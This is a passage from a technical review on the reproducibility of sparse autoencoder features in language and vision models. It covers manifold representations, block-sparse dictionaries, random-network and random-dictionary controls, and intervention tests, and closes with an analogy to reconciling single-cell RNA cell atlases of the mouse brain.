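Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains why SAEs with different seeds learn different features, but it can be only part of the explanation. Most of the seed comparisons counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At that threshold, four evenly spaced features are enough to guarantee a match for any direction in a plane, and a sphere in three dimensions needs about ten. Missing matches are therefore more likely for concepts that fill several dimensions or that a dictionary covers with few features.

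The values also need to lack natural boundaries. If the activations for days form seven tight clusters, one feature per day reconstructs them better than a rotated set of features would, so separate runs could well learn the same features.

The number of directions needed rises steeply with dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a concept that fills $q$ dimensions and has activations of length $t$. If fewer than $q$ features may be active for it, the number of features needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ is at least

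$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

where $k$ is the number that may be active and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With $k = 1$, halving the permitted error doubles this bound in a plane and multiplies it by 32 in six dimensions.

Once $k$ reaches $q$, a basis of $q$ directions is enough if strengths can be negative. But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an L1 penalty still favours additional directions, for the same reason that it favours a "blue square" feature. They did not prove this for TopK.

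### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe two main ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, reconstructs every point. In tiling, each feature responds to only part of the manifold. In the cleanest form of tiling, called shattering, these parts hardly overlap. In the mixed case, called dilution, several overlapping features are active at each point, the active set changes along the manifold, and there are far more features in total than dimensions.

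The definition of capture is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs. A circle around the origin spans two dimensions, but reaching the whole plane takes at least three features with non-negative strengths, because two can reach only the wedge between their directions.

To see how sparsity affects the outcome, Bhalla and colleagues simulated 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and values of $k$ from 3 to 25:

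- At low $k$, unrelated shapes shared features, and no compact group represented any one shape.
- At intermediate $k$, compact groups captured individual shapes.
- At high $k$, many redundant features were active at each point, which is dilution.

Capture was best near $k = 4$, which is surprising because the shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active features. A separate analysis of which features were active together found the clearest groups at $k$ between 8 and 16. The simulation supports an intermediate optimum but doesn't locate it precisely.

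The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B used five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 features. As features were added one at a time to the group for each manifold, the variance explained levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold spans. The one or two extra features needed because feature strengths can't be negative wouldn't account for this, so these SAEs were in the diluted regime.

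Some of this division may not be a failure. For the concept of years, most SAEs learned some features that followed the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The last digit and the decade vary independently over a long range of years. Engels and colleagues call a representation made of two independent parts reducible, so the SAEs may have separated two real components of the "years" manifold.

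### Recovering groups from co-activation

If the features for a manifold are scattered through a dictionary, researchers have to regroup them. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the cosine between their directions, but features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It gives each pattern $u$ of active and inactive features a probability $P(u)$ such that

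$$\log P(u) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, u_i u_j$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others.

Couplings are positive between features that jointly capture a manifold, because they are active together, and negative between features that shatter it, because one being active excludes the others. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings. A community-detection algorithm then groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

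On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the method recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group for how uncertain a scientific measurement is, which nobody had labelled in advance. In a comparison of similarity measures, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation clearly separated colours, days and temperature, while cosines and ordinary correlations did not. The comparison used only the top three features for each concept.

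Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping unreliable because some features respond to several concepts and the mixed couplings in dilution don't form clear communities. They do report that SAEs of different types agree much better on how points are arranged along a known manifold than on individual features. But any SAE that reconstructs these points accurately has to preserve their arrangement, so the agreement doesn't establish that a manifold is a unit of any of the dictionaries.

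### Learning blocks instead of directions

Another option is to build the larger unit into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced block-sparse featurizers, which reconstruct an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g$$

Each block $D_g$ contains a few directions, and $z_g$ contains their strengths, which may be negative. $S$ is the set of active blocks. In the simplest version, the encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly a concept is present, and its direction shows the concept's value.

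Rotating the directions within a block and adjusting $z_g$ to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The two dictionaries for the circle would therefore become one block, the plane. Individual directions in a block have no meaning of their own, so comparing runs requires matching whole subspaces.

Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so it can't determine the best block size. Fel and colleagues instead compared featurizers by how many bits each needs to describe an activation. Grouping directions into blocks shortens the list of what is active. Listing 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 180 bits. If each block has six directions, listing the same 120 directions separately, out of 24,576, takes about 1,090 bits. But larger blocks also have more strengths to record, which adds bits.

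For the vision model DINOv3, the most consistent of Fel and colleagues' three designs gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Description lengths near the minimum differed little, and the researchers treat the advantage of blocks as more reliable than any particular block size.

In the image model InceptionV1, for example, neurons and SAE features for curves each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered all of these ranges. Fel and colleagues nevertheless suspect that blocks won't apply directly to language, where concepts may have a hierarchical or temporal structure.

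Dalili and Mahdavi did apply a similar method to language. Their subspace-aware SAE selects groups of directions and adds a penalty that discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six, with 20 active, against SAEs with the same number of directions and 120 active features:

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
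| Full absorption of first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption for ten families, such as months or colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Preserving next-token predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The third measure used either one group or up to six ordinary features, so both had at most six directions. The result supports the idea that a group keeps related values together, though reconstruction is somewhat worse and explanation somewhat harder.

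The groups still don't correspond one to one with concepts. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons. In Mistral 7B, eight groups responded to the names of months, although one of them contained the complete ring of months in calendar order.

### Do the same blocks recur?

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested recurrence with simulated activations. They used 128 known concepts, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes, with four active at a time. They trained ten featurizers that differed only in the seed, each with 256 three-dimensional blocks and four active blocks. These conditions are favourable because there are two blocks available per concept and the number of active blocks matches the number of active concepts.

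Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in a single block. Results for other shapes varied between seeds. The same shape could occupy one block in one run, need two in another, and be poorly recovered even with eight in a third. Every shape fitted into one block in at least one run, so a single block can represent any of them.

When a shape split, its two blocks were usually almost perpendicular and represented different dimensions of the shape. Shapes still split when the number of blocks was changed to 128 or 512. With eight active blocks instead of four, every concept split. Blocks are therefore sensitive to $k$, as ordinary SAEs are.

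Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a rule called Tournament Top-K. If two blocks overlap too much, the rule allows only the stronger one to be active on a given input, and a block that is repeatedly the stronger one eventually comes to represent the concept alone. The rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on a harder dataset where some concepts tend to occur together.

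Blocks also merged concepts again, with up to three straight-line concepts in one block. Since a block has no preferred axes, it doesn't show which directions the concepts occupy. If the concepts vary independently, researchers could find those directions by testing for independent coordinates, but only after training.

Blocks still recovered the true concepts better than SAEs. With independent concepts, the best-matching block explained 77% of a concept's variance on average, compared with 36% for a single SAE feature and 65% for regrouped SAE features. When concepts occurred together, blocks stayed at 77% while regrouped features fell to 59%. The ten-seed test did not include ordinary SAEs, so it doesn't measure how much stability blocks add.

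### Geometric units or atomic directions

Bhalla and colleagues argue that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability, while Peng and colleagues expect good dictionaries to recover more and more atomic directions. Both could be right about different concepts, since a straight direction is the simplest case in the manifold model. For a particular concept, several tests could distinguish the two views:

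| Test | Expected with atomic directions | Expected with a manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the dictionary, with enough active features | The number of features for the concept levels off | Features can keep covering smaller parts |
| Retrain with another seed | The same features are active on the same inputs | The parts shift, but their joint subspace recurs |
| Fit a curve without Wednesday, then steer from Tuesday to Thursday along it | The answer changes from Tuesday to Thursday | Wednesday becomes likely in between |
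| Look for independent coordinates | Some rotation separates them | No rotation does |

The steering test is better than moving between known averages because the model has to respond to a value the researchers did not use to build the path.

Even a positive result wouldn't establish that the model computes with the shape. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and converts the sum to February in later layers, rather than rotating August by six places. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never named a month.

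Feucht and colleagues found no month circle at the position and layer where the model combines the two numbers. They found representations that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and 28 neurons in separate clusters for different periods. Most of these representations are circles too, so the result doesn't favour atomic directions. But it qualifies an earlier claim by Engels and colleagues, who concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the circles for days and months are the units of computation in such tasks. Those circles can still carry the input and the answer, but the most visible shape may be the wrong unit for explaining the calculation.

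The curve block in InceptionV1 can also reasonably be described as one large block or several smaller ones. Its response to orientation combines a pattern that repeats once per full turn (59% of the variance), one that repeats twice (18%) and one that repeats three times (12%). Orientation determines all three, so researchers who want to group what varies together could treat them as one block. But some neurons respond identically to a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which suggests that they use the second pattern separately. Researchers who want to group what the network uses together could therefore split the block.

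Using a larger unit therefore removes one source of instability, the arbitrary choice of directions within a subspace, but the choice of subspaces can still vary between runs. It could also make agreement too easy, because large subspaces, such as those of the unstable features in GPT-2, overlap substantially by chance. A single block containing the whole space would recur in every run without identifying any concept. Three-dimensional blocks in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be expected to overlap by only 0.4% by chance, so close matches between runs would be informative. Researchers would also have to vary the block size, because if a subspace recurs only when every run uses three dimensions per block, that setting may have determined its boundaries.

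## Testing whether a recurring feature belongs to the model

A feature can recur in every run because of the text or the training method, even if the model doesn't use it. But a feature that appears in only one run can still affect the model's output, as Braun and colleagues showed in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of reconstructing the activation. SAEs with different seeds learned quite different features, apparently because many sets of features can produce the same output. The features recurred when the SAEs also had to preserve the activations of later layers.

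Researchers therefore need controls that measure how much agreement they would find without a trained model or a trained dictionary, and interventions that test what the network does with a feature.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations and had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE. They tested whether a language model could use each explanation to distinguish tokens that activated the feature from other tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped.

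Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, so the same token never had the same vector twice. The scores fell almost to chance. In a random network, each token always starts from the same vector, and the random layers seem to preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. The features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

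Trained and random networks differ more clearly in some settings. The gap between them was larger in small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. Earlier work on chess models also found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data the way most words are.

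Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one, so recurrence seems to separate trained from random networks better than explanation scores do. Researchers could test individual features this way by checking whether SAEs for the random network contain a feature that fires on the same tokens. If a "lion" feature recurs in both networks, its recurrence is not evidence of anything the model learned, but it does not count against the feature either, because a trained model also has to represent which word it is reading.

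### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and froze either the decoder directions or the encoder rows at random values. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

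| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. A trained mask determines which features to replace, so the score reflects how well the dictionary works as a whole and gives little information about any single feature.

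Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. But across two models and several layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. The 0.8 limit also leaves more room for learning than it seems. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the possible cosine falls to 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

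The random decoder also shows that agreement and reasonable test scores, even together, are not enough to establish that a feature belongs to the model. If two researchers fix their decoders at random values drawn with the same seed, their decoder directions will be identical whatever text they use, so every feature will pass a comparison of directions. Both SAEs may still do moderately well on the tests.

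### Dictionaries that start from the same seed

Ordinary SAEs that share a seed have a weaker version of this problem. Gemma Scope is a widely used public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its developers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised every SAE in it with the same seed. Another group had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

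Two SAEs that start with the same feature directions can end with matching features even if they learn nothing in common. Suppose a feature starts with the same direction in both SAEs, and its final direction in each has a cosine of $c$ with that starting direction. If the changes in the two SAEs are unrelated, the cosine between the final directions is about $c^2$. The pair then passes a threshold of 0.7 whenever $c$ is at least 0.84.

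Decoder directions may well stay that close for part of training. After 5% of training, most directions in one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had barely moved, although the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. Features therefore probably match more easily between SAEs that share a seed if those SAEs have had little training.

If many matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, as in Ghosh and colleagues' examples, this suggests that the two training runs started from the same initialization. The matches could still be real, since both runs could have moved from that initialization towards the same useful direction. Retraining with another seed would settle whether they are.

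### Methods that make dictionaries agree

Some methods deliberately make dictionaries more alike. The archetypal SAE of Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, builds its decoder directions from the data. It first groups the activations into clusters and then computes the dictionary as

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is an average of centres. $\Lambda$ allows a small correction of limited length. These constraints are meant to keep the directions close to the data. On the image model DINOv2, the mean matched cosine was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, with almost the same variance explained.

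However, all these runs had started from the same dictionary, with one cluster centre per feature and no correction. Brzozowski and Chung separated this starting point from the constraint. The table gives the distance between two runs, which is 1 minus the mean matched cosine:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
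| Archetypal | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| TopK, started from the cluster centres | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start agreed better between runs than the archetypal SAE. In a further test on Pythia-160M, the archetypal runs started from different random dictionaries. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to the nearest feature in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. The constraint therefore slowed convergence in this setting. The experiments covered one layer of one language model and images of rabbits, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for the best settings.

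Fel and colleagues also compared dictionary directions with the final weights of image classifiers, which the networks certainly use. For the largest dictionary on a vision transformer, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest feature was 0.50 for the archetypal SAE and 0.29 for TopK. This is more direct evidence about the model than agreement between runs. But the starting dictionary may explain some of this result too, because cluster centres may resemble the average activations of image classes, which often point in similar directions to the classifier's weights.

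In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs in parallel and added a loss term, mutual feature regularisation, that encourages them to learn similar features. They did this because, in simulations, features found by several SAEs were more likely to correspond to the true ones. The method improved the reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2 small, so the SAEs apparently benefited from each other. But if one SAE finds a merged feature such as "blue square", the method also pushes the others towards it.

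In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook instead penalised large weights and trained each SAE separately. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from less than 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive at $k = 40$. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary. Their unpenalised SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their features had a match by decoder direction, whereas Lim and colleagues had found most features on the same model to be stable at $k = 64$.

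*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder direction by fixing their inner product at 1. On Gemma 2 2B, this improved agreement between runs with different seeds throughout training. No run used another run's features or starting point, so this agreement is better evidence of convergence than agreement between archetypal SAEs or between jointly trained SAEs.

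### What agreement proves once it is trained in

Agreement is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. A method with no randomness always gives the same dictionary for the same data, even on a random network. This is useful because two laboratories can work with the same list of features, but the perfect agreement is not evidence that the list is accurate.

For methods whose runs share a starting point, Brzozowski and Chung recommend starting the runs far apart instead and tracking the distance between them during training. For mutual feature regularisation, researchers could train two separate groups of SAEs and compare features between the groups. They could also apply any of these methods to a random network. If agreement rises as much there as on the trained network, the method is probably causing the increase.

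Even when separate runs really do converge on the same feature, this shows only that the activations and the loss lead them to it, and it could still be a merged feature. Researchers have to intervene in the network to find out whether the network uses that feature as a unit.

### Removing features and swapping siblings

The basic intervention is ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero and measures how the output changes. This gives an ambiguous answer when a parent feature has split. Suppose a base64 feature has become one feature for letters and one for digits, with directions

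$$d_{\text{letters}} = \frac{p + q}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d_{\text{digits}} = \frac{p - q}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $p$ is the direction for base64 and $q$ is a perpendicular direction for the difference between letters and digits. Removing the digit feature removes part of both $p$ and $q$, so an effect on the output doesn't show which of them the model uses.

Swapping the siblings is more informative. If researchers replace the digit feature with the letter feature at the same strength, $p$ stays the same and only $q$ changes. If the output doesn't change, later layers are not using the distinction on that text, and the parent is the better unit for explaining the model's behaviour there. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, the digit feature gave digits much less support as the next token than the letter feature did, so the swap should make a digit more likely. Researchers can then remove $p$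 and leave $q$ in place to test whether the model also uses the parent. The model may use both, in which case a complete account needs both the parent and the children.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation instead of removing it. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with randomly chosen features, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards each feature's explanation. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the SAE with the weight penalty. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 features because they had no valid explanation. If all 115 counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0%, and chance could explain the difference from 6.3%.

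Steering with a parent feature should promote what its children have in common. Steering with a child that has absorbed its parent will also promote this, because the child's direction contains the parent's. Researchers therefore have to remove the parent's direction from the child's and steer again to find out what the child adds.

### Replacing a feature with its match

If two features are the same unit, the model should behave the same when one replaces the other. Cao and colleagues tested this for their semantic optimal transport method, which compares the collections of activations on which features fire. They replaced 100 features from one layer with their matches from another layer and measured the model's next-token loss. They also had a language model judge whether the explanations of the two features in each pair were similar.

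Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 59% of the feature pairs matched by optimal transport had similar explanations, compared with 20% of those matched by the cosine between decoder directions. Yet the losses were almost the same, at 2.74784 for optimal transport and 2.74774 for cosine matching. One poor method did have a noticeably higher loss in GPT-2, where matching layers 5 and 11 by estimated causal effect gave 3.955, compared with 3.806 for optimal transport.

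The loss is usually insensitive because most features are inactive on most tokens. If a feature fires on 0.4% of tokens and a bad replacement raises the loss on those tokens by 0.1, the average rises by just 0.0004. That is more than the whole range among the four methods for Gemma's layers 12 and 13. A better test would use only tokens on which the feature or its match fires, and compare the replacement with removal:

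$$R = \frac{L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If removing the feature raises the loss, a value of 0 means that the match works as well as the original feature, and a value of 1 means that it works no better than removing the feature. The same test would work for SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. It would measure the effect on the model's predictions, whereas stitching measures only reconstruction error.

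When a parent feature has split, each child should give a low $R$ on its own cases and a high $R$ on its sibling's. If the children together give a low $R$ on every case, they can replace the parent, but this doesn't show that the model needs the finer distinctions, which the sibling swap tests separately.

Cao and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees a correct match. If their estimated distances are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the feature that appears closest in the sample is truly the closest whenever the true distances to the closest and second-closest features differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. A parent feature that has split evenly may be almost equally far from two children, so this difference is close to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Researchers should then report both children instead of forcing a one-to-one match.

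### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted a feature's effects from the model's weights. They multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into scores for the next token. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, although this share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose.

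They checked the predictions by removing 100 such features per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also removed baseline features that fired at the same position and had decoder directions of the same length, but had no coherent group of tokens. Removing the chosen feature changed the predicted token's score more than removing the baseline feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the baseline features.

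Other features affect where the next layer directs its attention. Liu and Deng found them by multiplying decoder directions by that layer's attention weights. They singled out features that would direct over 95% of a position's attention to ten other features. In each test, removing one of them changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much, by the median, as removing a matched feature. A feature can therefore have a specific role in the network even if it has no clear link to any word.

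Weights can show whether the features produced by a split have different roles. For example, Bricken and colleagues' features for "the" in mathematical and machine-learning text promoted different nouns, which is evidence for treating them as separate features. If two features from a split promote the same tokens and affect attention in the same way, the split may have no consequences for the model, though other parts of later layers could still respond to them differently.

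The method can't identify merged features as reliably. Apart from a rescaling step, adding directions adds their token scores. A "blue square" feature would therefore promote words related to "blue" and words related to "square", whether or not the network treats the combination as a unit.

### Keeping the features that affect the loss

Removing thousands of features one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, removing it changes the model's loss by approximately

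$$\Delta L \approx -f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activation. The size of this estimate is the feature's attribution. It is less accurate for large changes, such as removing a feature that helps to reconstruct a massive activation.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) used attribution to look for a reusable core of features in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 features and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the attribution among the candidates. They then copied this set's encoder rows into a new SAE, froze them and trained everything else from scratch. After seven of these cycles, the last two sets shared 197 features.

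Each new SAE received the previous core's encoder rows, so these 197 features did not recur independently. The experiment does show that the rows stayed useful when each SAE had to learn new decoder directions for them. Martin-Linares and Ling also exempted the core from the limit on active features during these cycles, which gave it an advantage over the other features. Since SAEs with random encoders did fairly well on some of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, a useful control would be to start with a core of random encoder rows and count how many survive.

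The selection also favours parents over their children. Candidates come only from the existing core and the first part of the Matryoshka SAE, which tends to contain broad features. Each candidate's score is a high percentile of its attribution across tokens. If that is the 99th percentile, a feature that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens scores zero, however much it matters when it fires. Even the stable features in GPT-2 fired less often than that on average. A "lion" feature could therefore be missing from the core only because lions are rare in the text. To compare a parent with its children fairly, researchers would have to calculate attribution only on the tokens where the parent or one of its children is active.

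## How cell atlases are reconciled

Cell biologists have a similar problem when they sort cells into types, such as the light-sensitive rods of the retina, because the groups their algorithms find change with the data and the settings. A cell atlas lists the cell types of a tissue or a whole organism. Some organs now have more than one atlas, so researchers can check how well independently made lists agree.

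### From cells to clusters

Nearly all cells in an animal contain the same genes, but each uses only some of them at a given time. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in each of thousands or millions of cells. The result is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene, which means more than 20,000 columns for a mouse.

To find cell types, researchers usually pick the genes that vary most and compress the data to a few dozen dimensions. They then link each cell to those most similar to it, and an algorithm finds clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. A resolution setting controls how finely the algorithm divides the cells. In *Label-free multi-metric pipeline for reproducible clustering*, Yousef, Simone and colleagues (2026) clustered 56,279 cells from mouse retinas and got between 20 and 41 clusters, depending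 on the resolution. When they labelled each cluster with its most common major cell type, over 99.9% of cells kept the same label at every resolution, so changing the resolution almost exclusively affected the divisions within major types.

RNA counts also depend on the laboratory, the chemicals and the handling of the tissue. Some researchers sequence RNA from whole cells and others only from cell nuclei, which lack the RNA that has already moved into the rest of the cell. These technical differences, called batch effects, can be larger than the differences between similar cell types. Software can reduce them by shifting datasets towards each other, but if a cell type occurs in only one dataset, the software can wrongly merge it with another type.

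### Why two analyses find different clusters

In his essay *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics*, Gibson (2022) writes that when his group reanalyses public datasets, it often finds 20% more or fewer clusters than the original study, and only 50% to 70% of the cell-type assignments are equivalent. These figures come from his group's experience, not a systematic survey. He attributes the differences to choices such as which cells to discard, how to normalise the counts and which algorithm to use. Even when these choices are identical, he finds that clustering separate parts of one dataset typically puts only 80% to 90% of cells in the same cluster.

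Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a new cluster needs. "Splitters" may accept a cluster that differs from its neighbours in as few as ten genes, while "lumpers" prefer fewer, broader clusters. Gibson considers both approaches legitimate. He asks researchers to publish their criteria and code, to report how stable their clusters are when the analysis is repeated, and to consider basing later analyses only on cells that stay in the same cluster.

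How stable clusters are depends on which step researchers repeat. Yousef and colleagues compared repeatedly clustering random subsets of the cells with retraining the neural network that compresses the data, using five random seeds. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement, and required a score of at least 0.8 between seeds.

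Rods have no established subtypes, yet a division of rods into three clusters was stable when the cells were resampled. Even the least stable cluster had an average overlap of 0.84 with its closest counterpart, but agreement between random seeds was only 0.74. Bipolar cells, which relay signals from the rods, have about 15 known subtypes. Their 16 clusters had an agreement of 0.95 between seeds, although one small cluster had an overlap of only 0.39 under resampling. Judged by resampling alone, the doubtful rod clusters would have looked better than the well-supported bipolar clusters.

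Agreement between seeds can also be misleading. With another type of network, four of five seeds produced nearly the same three rod clusters. But cells in one cluster had 2.7 times as many counted RNA molecules as cells in the largest, which suggests a difference in measurement quality. When Yousef and colleagues gave the network each cell's RNA count and its share of RNA from ribosomal genes, the division disappeared. They consider a technical cause likely but not established.

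Their test doesn't prove that rods are all alike. In simulations, the first network missed weakly separated groups, with agreement between 0.73 and 0.76. The result for rods also depended on the normalisation, and the researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 after seeing some of the retinal results.

### MetaNeighbor

To compare clusters from different laboratories, researchers need a method that tolerates batch effects. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018) introduced one called MetaNeighbor in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*. It works as follows:

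1. Choose a set of genes, usually those that vary most, and calculate how strongly each pair of cells correlates across them.
2. Hide the cluster labels in one dataset.
3. Let the labelled cells in the other datasets "vote" on each hidden cell. A hidden cell gets a high score for cluster A if it is more similar to the cells in A than to other labelled cells.
4. Rank the hidden cells by their score for A, then reveal their labels and check whether the cells of some cluster B are near the top.

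The result is an AUROC, here the probability that a random cell from B ranks above a random cell from outside B. The ranking includes only cells from the same dataset, so a batch effect that changes all their scores equally does not affect the AUROC.

Crow and colleagues first tested the method on easy distinctions. Across eight datasets, it separated neurons from other brain cells with an average AUROC of 0.80, even with randomly chosen genes. Information about a cell's type is therefore spread over a large part of its genes. They then tested 45 subtypes of interneurons, which mostly inhibit other nearby neurons. The subtypes came from three studies, and 24 showed evidence of replication.

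In a large atlas, a high AUROC can be weak evidence that two clusters match. Suppose a cluster of 95 cells has an AUROC of 0.95 in a dataset of 4.4 million. On average, about 220,000 other cells (5%) then rank above a cell from the cluster. The score shows that the match is in the right broad group, but dozens of neighbouring clusters might score almost as well.

Researchers therefore use two stricter criteria. The first is a reciprocal best match, in which each of two clusters has its highest score with the other. The second is the one-vs-best score, which *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (2021) describes as the AUROC for the cluster most similar to the original one against the second most similar. A value of 0.5 means that the method can't distinguish between these two clusters.

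### Two atlases of the mouse brain

In 2023, two groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain. The Allen Institute sequenced mainly whole cells and found 5,322 clusters, while the Broad Institute sequenced nuclei and found 5,030. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) compared all the clusters in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, using MetaNeighbor on all 8.3 million cells and nuclei.

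Almost every cluster had a counterpart in the other atlas with an AUROC above 0.95. But only 2,009 pairs were reciprocal best matches, covering 38% of the Allen clusters and 40% of the Broad clusters. Stricter thresholds left 612 high-confidence pairs, about 12% of each atlas.

Clusters vary greatly in size, so these shares change when researchers count cells instead of clusters. The 2,009 pairs contained 50% of the Allen cells and 76% of the Broad nuclei. The ten largest Broad clusters contained 52% of the nuclei, so a few matches among them can greatly raise the Broad share.

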